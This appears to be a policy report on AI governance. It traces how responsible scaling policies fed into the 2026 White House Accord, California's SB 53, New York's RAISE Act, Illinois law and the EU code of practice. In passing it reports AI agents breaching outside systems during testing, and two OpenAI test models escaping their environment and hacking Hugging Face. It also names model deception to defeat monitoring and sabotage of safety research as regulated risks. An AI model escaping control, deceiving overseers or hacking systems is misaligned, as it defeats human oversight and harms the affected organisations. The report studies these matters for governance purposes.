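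They suggested that the codes follow principles agreed by the G7 group of rich democracies. The G7's own voluntary code for AI developers was less than a month old, and they were already using this voluntary agreement to argue against binding rules.

Advocates of RSPs played no visible part in the proposal. France and Germany each had a promising AI company to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively, and both companies had lobbied against strict rules for foundation models. The idea that only applications are dangerous also conflicts with the reasoning behind RSPs, under which a model can be too dangerous to train further before anyone has built a product with it.

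The proposal failed. In December 2023 negotiators agreed on binding duties for developers of general-purpose models, with additional duties for the most powerful models. The final act kept a code of practice, but as a way for companies to show they were complying with the law.

### Letters on California's SB 1047

Both sides could use the companies' voluntary commitments in the 2024 fight over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, repeatedly said it asked large AI companies to test their models for catastrophic risks, as they had already committed to do. Companies that opposed it then had to explain why they objected to being legally required to do what they had promised.

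In a letter to Wiener that August, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the federal government should set the rules for frontier AI because the technology affected national security and competitiveness, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation.

In July, Anthropic asked for amendments that would have removed much of the state's power to act before a disaster, on the grounds that detailed rules would quickly go out of date. After Wiener accepted some of its changes, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom in August that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. He noted that the safety plans the bill required resembled the policies that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already adopted, but that some companies still had no such policy, others were vague about theirs, and nothing prevented a company from misleading the public about its tests.

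Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which had the first RSP, used the weaknesses of voluntary policies to argue for SB 1047, as Christiano had hoped outsiders would. His support was qualified, and it came after Anthropic had helped to weaken the bill. The Center for AI Safety, which had welcomed the White House commitments the year before, co-sponsored the bill through its advocacy arm.

Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his veto message he objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public a false sense of security, and that it did not consider whether a model was used in high-risk settings. He did not argue that companies' voluntary policies were sufficient.

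### Voluntary partnership in exchange for relief from state law

After the veto, the main debate in Washington moved to federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the ban. Its supporters mostly argued that companies could not comply with fifty sets of rules and that requiring them to would benefit China, and neither argument depended on the White House commitments.

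OpenAI connected voluntary arrangements to preemption. In its March 2025 proposals for the AI Action Plan, it suggested a voluntary partnership in which AI companies would give the federal government access and share what they had learned. In return, the government would relieve them of the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures. In August, while California was considering a new safety bill, SB 53, OpenAI wrote to Governor Newsom and asked the state to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with the relevant federal agency.

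This is the clearest case of a company asking to exchange a voluntary commitment for freedom from a binding rule. The EU's code complicates the case, because companies choose whether to sign it but it is a means of complying with binding European law. The federal agreements had no such law behind them. OpenAI based its argument on its cooperation with governments and did not need safety advocates' praise for RSPs to make it.

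The Trump administration later favored preempting state AI laws without much federal law to replace them. Its July 2025 Action Plan proposed withholding federal AI money from states with "burdensome" AI rules, while leaving states free to pass "prudent laws." The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposed that Congress override state AI laws and create no new regulatory body.

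OpenAI, meanwhile, moved toward binding rules. On 2 June 2026 it published a blueprint for a federal framework. According to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), the company proposed a "reverse federalism" that would codify recent and pending state laws nationally. This is evidence that companies do not always offer promises in order to avoid laws. Once several states had begun to legislate, a single national version of their rules was more attractive to a large developer than a growing collection of different ones. Whether such a law would set a minimum or a maximum standard depends mainly on whether states could still pass stricter rules.

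Companies also took an offer of shared standards to the G7 summit that summer. The Washington think tank Brookings, in *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), advised governments to accept the offer only with changes that would include government and civil society in the process and make the results enforceable. The Future of Life Institute had taken a harder line in May, after reports that the White House might create a working group to oversee tests of powerful models before release. The institute's Aguirre responded that officials were recognizing that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate," in a statement published in Hardin's *White House working group on AI* (2026).

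### The White House Accord of September 2026

Four months later the White House chose self-regulation, at a time when demand for law was stronger than in 2023. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a month in which a researcher resigned publicly from Anthropic with a warning about existential risk, Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and companies disclosed that AI agents had breached outside systems, including government websites, during testing. In mid-September Senate negotiators were considering a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and allow Washington to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

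On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the July 2023 commitments, were not among the signatories. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that the companies accepted:

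- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

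The companies promised more on outside checks than Anthropic had in its first RSP. But the four layers mostly specify who checks the controls, and they contain no if-then commitment that would oblige a company to stop. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, made a similar criticism for Brookings in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), arguing that companies remained free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

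*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes the signatories as writing that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." This wording is weaker than the Biden administration's language about the July 2023 commitments. Trump had promised earlier the same day to "never stifle" the technology's growth.

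The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, Mascellino reported, so the signed text left those standards for later. Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise," and said he would consult the industry before naming someone to oversee the agreement.

### Who used the accord against legislation

Also on 29 September, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, adopt safety plans, and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security. Warner asked for unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Ted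 Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, objected.

Republican politicians and officials took very different positions that day. This account relies mostly on Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

| Who | Position on legislation | How voluntary rules came into it |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump | Would not support limits on AI development | Praised "tremendous self-policing" and called the accord "morally binding" |
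| Mike Johnson, Speaker of the House | Did not commit to any bill; Congress would "continue to assess" | Described the industry's internal controls and layers of review when discussing what Congress would do |
| Ted Cruz | Blocked Warner's bill, but said he was working on another with senators from both parties | Gave other reasons: too much power for the board, conflicting state laws, competition with China, and haste |
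| Senator Thom Tillis | Doubted that one meeting could settle regulation | Wanted to learn which "self-imposed" rules companies could work under, perhaps with some form of certification |

Johnson comes closest to doing what the critics predicted. He told reporters what the companies had promised, when they might have expected to hear what Congress would require. He also seems to have thought the promises were stronger than they were. Before the White House released the text, he had spoken of "consequences" for companies that fell short (Gold and Talcott, *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, 2026), but the signed document contained none (The News International, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, 2026).

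There is good reason to doubt that the accord stopped a law, though, because bipartisan talks in the Senate had already stalled. Everett and Gold (2026) reported this in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* on the morning of 29 September, hours before the White House published the accord, and wrote that senators might not even manage to introduce a bipartisan bill before the November elections. Senators may have known that the meeting was coming, and a pledge can reduce pressure to legislate before anyone signs it. But Cruz's stated objections were about who would hold power under the bill, which no voluntary pledge could have resolved.

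The pledge did not satisfy the bill's supporters either. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price. While arguing for the bill, Senator Andy Kim mentioned the safety steps some companies had already taken, and the Republican Josh Hawley called for mandatory testing of frontier models. Two days later, Warner promised to keep pushing his bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

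### How safety advocates received it

Safety advocates were much less welcoming of the 2026 agreement than they had been of the July 2023 commitments. The News International cited advocates who said that "morally binding" did not mean enforceable. Alex Pascal, the executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told the Associated Press that only robust liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Other critics attacked the agreement as self-policing, and Common Dreams took its headline, *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026), from one description of the agreement.

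*Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), from the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments. It also covers the launch of Team Human, a public movement demanding an international agreement to slow AI down.

The exception was Amodei, a prominent safety advocate who also heads a company that the accord covers. He signed it, but told reporters that it was only "a start." *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) contrasts his remark with the announcement by Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership. Amodei had attached a similar caveat to RSPs at Bletchley in 2023. He made the caveat publicly both times, but in 2026 the officials he was dealing with had little interest in acting on it.

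Trump probably did not need the advocates' approval to prefer self-regulation. He had dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" earlier that month, and when reporters asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." The advocates may still have indirectly influenced the accord's content, since its signatories accepted testing and monitoring for dangerous capabilities, which METR and others had spent years persuading companies to adopt. But that influence does not explain why the White House made the accord voluntary.

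## Did responsible scaling policies become the template for SB 53 and other laws?

These laws took their form from company policies. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice all call for large AI developers to write a document much like an RSP and follow it. Under the two American laws, each company decides what the document contains, including whether to promise to pause. Under the EU code, companies should proceed only if the risk is acceptable, though each company first proposes what "acceptable" means.

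### The case that RSPs became law

Supporters of RSPs can cite the text of SB 53. In the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), lawmakers noted that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the practice of writing and publishing frontier AI frameworks, the law's name for companies' safety documents. They added that some companies were not reporting enough to protect the public, so reporting had to become mandatory. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats this finding almost word for word.

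Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, described it in the same way. A press release from his office lists the voluntary commitments of Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and says the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments to establish a level playing field." This is close to the path from voluntary standard to law that Hubinger described in 2023.

Williams and Freund, two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), make the broadest claim. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they count 11 companies that adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic, and write that these frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. But negotiators agreed on the EU AI Act less than three months after Anthropic published the first RSP, so the RSP had little influence on the act's general duties to assess and reduce risk. Company frameworks could have had more influence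 on the code of practice that independent experts later wrote to spell out those duties. Williams and Freund point to the code in a footnote.

Some of the people involved in the 2023 debate also worked on the code. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of its working groups, and Markus Anderljung, who had argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough, was a vice-chair of another. Campos, who had asked governments not to adopt RSPs as public policy, co-wrote *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which matched existing company practices to the code's measures.

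By then, government rules and company policies were influencing each other. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample policy for developers to adapt, draws mainly on the EU code and secondarily on METR's survey of company policies. Two years earlier, METR was describing RSPs to governments that had no such rules.

Supporters can also point out that SB 53 lets California's attorney general sue a large developer for failing to follow its own framework. In 2023, nobody could fine Anthropic for ignoring its RSP, except perhaps by treating the broken promise as deception. The duty to follow a framework also covers companies that would never have volunteered. Christiano had argued that RSPs could not replace regulation partly because they would not bind such companies.

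### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047, California's first attempt, went further than SB 53. The version the legislature passed in August 2024 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety and security protocol describing their tests and the conditions under which they would shut a model down. This requirement resembled an RSP, as Amodei told Newsom at the time.

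SB 1047 would also have set a standard that companies could not write for themselves. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm," such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing such harm, even if they had carefully followed their protocol. They would have had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. The attorney general could have sued over violations that caused serious harm or an imminent threat, with penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations.

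An earlier version had also put duties on cloud companies that rent out computing power for training, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*. Eight California members of Congress were among the bill's opponents and wrote to Newsom that its underlying concerns were "hypothetical," according to Mission Local. Senator Scott Wiener's office called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations" in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*.

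Newsom then convened a group of experts to advise the state. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), completed that June, recommended an approach based on "trust but verify." In July, Wiener rebuilt a smaller bill, SB 53, around the group's recommendations. The new version would require the largest companies to make public disclosures, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. It did not restore the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

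SB 53 lost more provisions before it passed. The San Francisco Public Press described a draft with third-party audits and escalating fines, neither of which is in the enacted law. The newspaper also reported that tech companies had lobbied for a weaker bill (Winshell, 2025, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*). *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late changes also narrowed whistleblower protections. The new protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other staff must rely on California's older whistleblower law.

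Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after vetoing SB 1047. His signing statement called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) quotes him as saying elsewhere that the bill "does a little, not enough."

### What the enacted SB 53 requires

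SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and has two tiers of duties. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting its affiliates. Only large developers must have a framework, so a well-funded start-up with little revenue could train a very powerful model without one.

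A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The document has to describe how the company approaches ten subjects:

- using national standards, international standards and industry best practices
- setting and testing thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
- applying safeguards according to the results of those tests
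- reviewing the results and the safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- using outside parties to assess risks and safeguards
- updating the framework
- protecting unreleased model weights
- identifying and responding to serious incidents
- making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry all of this out
- managing risks from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model evades oversight

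The law covers nearly all of METR's five components of a good RSP, but it requires companies only to describe their approach. A company must explain how it sets thresholds and its approach to outside assessors, but the law does not specify where thresholds should be or require the company to hire assessors. Pausing is not on the list of things a company must describe.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is broader than the one in Anthropic's first RSP, which set the threshold at thousands of deaths. SB 53 covers a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to contribute by giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or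 by escaping its developer's or user's control.

SB 53 also requires all frontier developers to publish basic information with each new model, and large ones to add summaries of their risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they do so in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

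Developers must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow, and most of its categories require a death, an injury, or harm caused by a catastrophic risk. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to defeat monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

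Several published accounts overstate the force of SB 53. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* gives fines of up to $10 million for repeated violations, but the enacted maximum is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Some accounts describe mandatory audits, which were in the earlier draft but not the enacted law. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says the law turns debates about safety into a duty of care that courts can evaluate. The statute mentions "due care" only in its statement of purpose, which says that collective safety will depend in part on developers taking it. A court can decide whether a company followed its framework, but the act provides no general standard for judging whether the framework was careful enough.

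Analysts also disagree about the "verify" half of the experts' slogan. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, that this approach lets government bodies check companies' claims about risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that SB 53 offers no systematic way to do so, and that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The statute supports the critics on this point, since it gives the state reports but no auditors or inspectors. Singer and colleagues themselves say that California will need stronger evaluation and better incident reporting, and they call the law "a critical first step." Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the report, helped lead the expert group behind the slogan and has since joined Anthropic.

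### New York and Illinois

New York began with a law closer to SB 1047, the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 19 December 2025. According to Orrick's *New York enacts landmark AI transparency law* (2026), the act applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing and prohibited them from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of severe harm.

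The final act does not include that ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk. Industry pressure had conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger rules, according to Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, and the governor and lawmakers agreed to amend the act. The amendment replaced much of the text with California's but kept several of the original provisions (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 (the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

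New York's law is still somewhat stricter than SB 53. Companies must describe "in detail" how they handle nearly the same list of subjects. They must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million after a first violation. Large developers must also file a statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and help pay for the office's work. The office can write regulations and consider further reporting requirements, so New York can ask companies for more information without passing another law.

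Illinois went further in July 2026. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act borrows many of its core duties from California and New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the act newly requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. The audit duty starts in January 2028. Hubinger had wanted such a requirement in RSPs in 2023, and California had dropped one from its own bill.

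### The EU Code of Practice

The EU code is a voluntary way to comply with binding law. The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks." The European Commission says that signing the code gives them less paperwork and more legal certainty than proving compliance by other means. The act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The experts who led the drafting wrote, in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that they assumed only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

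In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) ask each company for a safety and security framework. As in an RSP, the company defines risk levels by what its models can do and states which safeguards it will need at each level. The levels must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond what the current model has reached. The company must also leave a safety margin for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail.

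The rest of the process is closer to the conventional risk management that Campos had recommended. A company must identify risks systematically, write scenarios, estimate the likelihood and severity of harm, decide whether the risk is acceptable, and keep monitoring after release. This addresses part of his complaint about RSPs, but it does not require the numerical limit he wanted, because a company may describe a risk as "moderate" and set its own test for what is acceptable.

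Under Measure 4.2, companies that sign promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable," a rule the American laws lack. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must address them before continuing. It may have to withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, then add safeguards and reassess the risks.

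The company makes this decision itself, using criteria it wrote. But it must justify those criteria in its framework and explain each decision to proceed in a report to the European Commission's AI Office. In 2023, companies did not have to submit their RSPs to any regulator.

### What each document requires

In this comparison, "RSP" means Anthropic's first responsible scaling policy. "Company chooses" means the company decides the content. "Law sets" or "code sets" means someone other than the company has set a requirement.

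| | Anthropic's RSP, 2023 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Company chooses | Company chooses and describes its method | Company chooses and describes its method in detail | Company chooses the levels; code sets their form |
| Safeguards | Company chooses | Company chooses | Company chooses | Code sets the aim: withstand attack and keep risk acceptable |
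| Security | Company chooses: at ASL-3, stop most non-state attackers | Company chooses how to protect unreleased weights | Company chooses how to protect unreleased weights | Code sets a minimum: plan for outsiders and insiders, and use listed measures or equivalents |
| Governance | Company chooses: a responsible officer who reports to the board | Company chooses; law sets protection for some whistleblowers | Company chooses; law sets a duty to file with a state office | Code sets a duty to assign responsibility and report to the AI Office |
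| Outside review | Company chooses: experts help with tests, with no audit at ASL-3 | Company chooses; no audit | Company chooses; no audit | Code sets access for independent evaluators, with exceptions |
| Promise to pause | Company chooses: pause if safeguards lag behind | Company chooses; binding while it stays in the framework | Company chooses; binding while it stays in the framework | Code sets an outcome: proceed only if risk is acceptable, by the company's criteria |
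| Changing the policy | Board approval and publication | Law sets publication with reasons within 30 days | Law sets publication with reasons within 30 days | Code sets a log of changes and a copy to the AI Office within five business days |
| Largest penalty | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Under the AI Act, 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

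### A worked example: breaking a promise to pause

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue publishes a framework with one firm promise. If a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the company will stop training until it has protected the weights against theft. In March, tests show that its newest model can do this, and the security work will take another six months.

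**The company ignores its framework.** It finishes training and releases the model. This violates California law, which requires large developers to comply with their frameworks. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million, which is 0.05 percent of the company's revenue. If the company also falsely claims that it followed its framework, that is a second violation. SB 53 itself does not authorize anyone to halt the training or withdraw the model. Somebody must also discover the breach, most likely an employee or an outsider who compares the company's published test results with its promise.

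From 2027, New York could take similar action, with a penalty of up to $3 million if the company had broken the law before. From 2028, an auditor in Illinois might find the breach during an annual audit.

In the EU, a company that had signed the code would have broken Measure 4.2, unless it could show that the risk was acceptable. The code is optional, so the legal question would be whether the company had failed its duty under the AI Act to reduce systemic risk. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information and access to a model, and to order a recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The company could be fined up to about $60 million.

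**The company rewrites its text first.** In February, when managers see the problem coming, they replace "we will stop training" with "we will consider additional safeguards." SB 53 allows this if the company follows its old framework's amendment procedure and the new version still covers all ten subjects, so it cannot drop thresholds altogether. The company must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, but no official has to accept the justification. It can then continue training without breaking a promise. It could even keep training for up to a month before telling the public about the change, though it would risk a claim that its outdated website was misleading in the meantime.

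The RAISE Act leads to almost the same result, although New York's new office could later require companies to send it their frameworks directly. An Illinois auditor would presumably check whether the company complies with its revised framework.

Rewriting its framework helps the company less under the EU code. The AI Office would receive an unredacted copy of the new framework and a log explaining the change. The framework would have to remain "state-of-the-art," and the company would still have to show that the model's risk was acceptable. This would be easier for a company whose criteria were loose from the start, so the result depends on how closely the AI Office examines the criteria.

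SB 1047 would also have constrained the company after the rewrite, because the bill's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk did not depend on the contents of the company's protocol. The ban would have covered release but not continued training.

### The first tests in 2026

The first public accusation under SB 53 was against OpenAI. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that this rating required special safeguards against a model deceiving its overseers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI disputed the claim, and the disagreement was over the meaning of a sentence (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

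OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said the safety report it published with the model had clarified it. OpenAI also judged that the model lacked such autonomy but acknowledged it had no definitive way to measure this. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

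The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and California appears to have announced no penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026. The dispute shows that the law gives companies a reason to avoid precise commitments, because a company can break only the commitments it has made, and vague wording makes a violation harder to prove. Habryka made a similar point about voluntary RSPs in 2023, and a legal penalty strengthens the incentive.

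Williams and Freund note that Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its new statutory obligations. SB 53 requires a company to follow its frontier AI framework, so promises that appear only in Anthropic's RSP are probably still voluntary, apart from the ban on misleading statements. If so, the law has codified the general idea of an RSP without making the original RSP enforceable.

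In late July, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. This follows from the statute's definitions, since the hack apparently injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI disclosed the hack voluntarily. Pho reported that Wiener thought Newsom should have accepted the original bill. Fifteen states then demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

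Three weeks later OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, and to require developers to monitor them for behavior that could breach another organization's systems, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. RSPs had addressed danger before release from the start, since Anthropic's 2023 policy could stop training as well as deployment. SB 53 requires companies to describe how they manage the internal use of their models, but its reporting rules exclude nearly all accidents that cause no death or injury.

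### Floor or ceiling

Voluntary practice can be a starting point for stricter law or the limit of what law requires. In his 2026 post on version 3 of Anthropic's policy, Karnofsky wrote that the law now calls for "an RSP-ish policy" but comes nowhere near requiring ambitious safeguards or pauses. That is accurate for the American states but a little harsh on the EU code. Measure 4.2 of the code requires a company to hold back under some conditions, although the company has a large part in defining them.

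The best evidence that company policies acted as a ceiling on legislation comes from a stronger rule that two legislatures passed. California's in 2024 and New York's in 2025 both approved a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Newsom vetoed the California bill, and Hochul negotiated the ban out of New York's. The laws eventually adopted in both states require companies to write a framework and follow it, which is roughly what the leading companies had already promised to do. Karnofsky predicted in 2023 that company rules would serve as a minimum wherever political support for stronger rules was high. The votes in both legislatures suggest considerable support, but it was not enough to overcome the two governors.

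RSPs did not necessarily cause this retreat. SB 1047 combined a company-written protocol with an outside standard, so using RSPs as a template did not stop legislators from asking for more. Newsom's stated objections concerned which models the bill covered, and Andrews attributes the changes in New York to industry pressure. But company frameworks made it easier to accept weaker laws, because they gave each governor an alternative that the largest companies already followed. It is hard to tell from the texts how much this mattered.

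There is also evidence that the template served as a floor for later laws. Within a year of SB 53, New York added faster reporting, higher penalties and an office that can write rules, and Illinois added audits. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three laws are concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. This shared starting point seems to have made it easier for each state to add requirements. The EU code also went beyond company practice by requiring companies to justify their criteria to an authority with power to act on them.

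Critics who say that SB 53 gave companies what they wanted are partly right. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that the law amounts to adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and being honest about it. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. But OpenAI had asked the state to accept other agreements in its place, and supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it. The law also benefited companies in a way voluntary policies could not, by making their larger rivals publish frameworks too. That fits the commercial motive Dana and Nadler described.

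Federal law may settle the question. Wiener said in February that SB 53 would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), while Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that it would be inadequate. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, has asked for a national law with mandatory safety standards and some mechanism for a pause, which would go well beyond SB 53. If Congress copied SB 53 and let states add to it, Illinois could keep its audits. If Congress copied SB 53 and overrode state laws, those audits would be cancelled before the first one took place, and no state could require more than a framework that each company writes for itself.

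## Did companies keep the policies that advocates had backed?

Anthropic, whose policy won the most praise from safety advocates, has reported only small lapses in following it. But by July 2026 it had revised the policy eight times, loosening or removing several commitments before they came due, including its general promise to pause. Late in 2026 OpenAI shelved a model and Anthropic delayed training another, both for safety reasons, though it is doubtful that a written policy required either company to act.

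Advocates gave these policies credibility on the understanding that companies would keep them. Christiano valued Anthropic's commitment to define ASL-4 before scaling past ASL-3, and Hubinger answered critics by quoting the company's promise to pause. Anthropic has since changed or dropped both of these 2023 commitments.

### Publishing a policy and following it

The easiest promise to check is the one sixteen companies made at Seoul in May 2024, to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. A year after that deadline, Williams and Freund counted twelve companies with a framework, including Anthropic. At least four of the sixteen therefore had no framework that the researchers counted, and more than four if some of the twelve had not made the promise at Seoul.

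Outsiders can rarely see whether a company follows its published framework. When Anthropic released version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, it reviewed its first year under the policy and listed four places where it had fallen short of the letter of version 1.0.

| What version 1.0 required | What Anthropic did | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Test models every three months | Finished its latest round three days late | Extended the interval to six months |
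| Use the sample autonomy tasks | Replaced them without updating the policy, which the old wording arguably required | Dropped fixed tests; staff must now argue that a model is far enough from a threshold |
| Draw out a model's full abilities | Left basic techniques out of some tests, such as letting the model reason step by step | Began tracking such gaps |
| Keep a sixfold safety margin | Ran tests in one area that were not designed to show the margin | Replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates |

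Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk, and a three-day delay is minor. But in two of the four cases, the interval and the margin, the company responded by relaxing the rule it had failed to meet. It said that rushing made the tests worse and that nobody could yet calculate a reliable margin. It also kept the rule that a fourfold increase in effective compute calls for new tests. An outside auditor might have accepted all this, but in 2024 Anthropic both wrote the rules and judged its own compliance.

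### Commitments that changed before they came due

Version 2.0 also weakened the one trigger that an outsider could in principle have checked. Under the 2023 policy, a model that passed three of five autonomy tasks would have moved up to ASL-3. From October 2024, the same result was only a "checkpoint" that called for more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic had decided that abilities at that level did not need ASL-3 protections.

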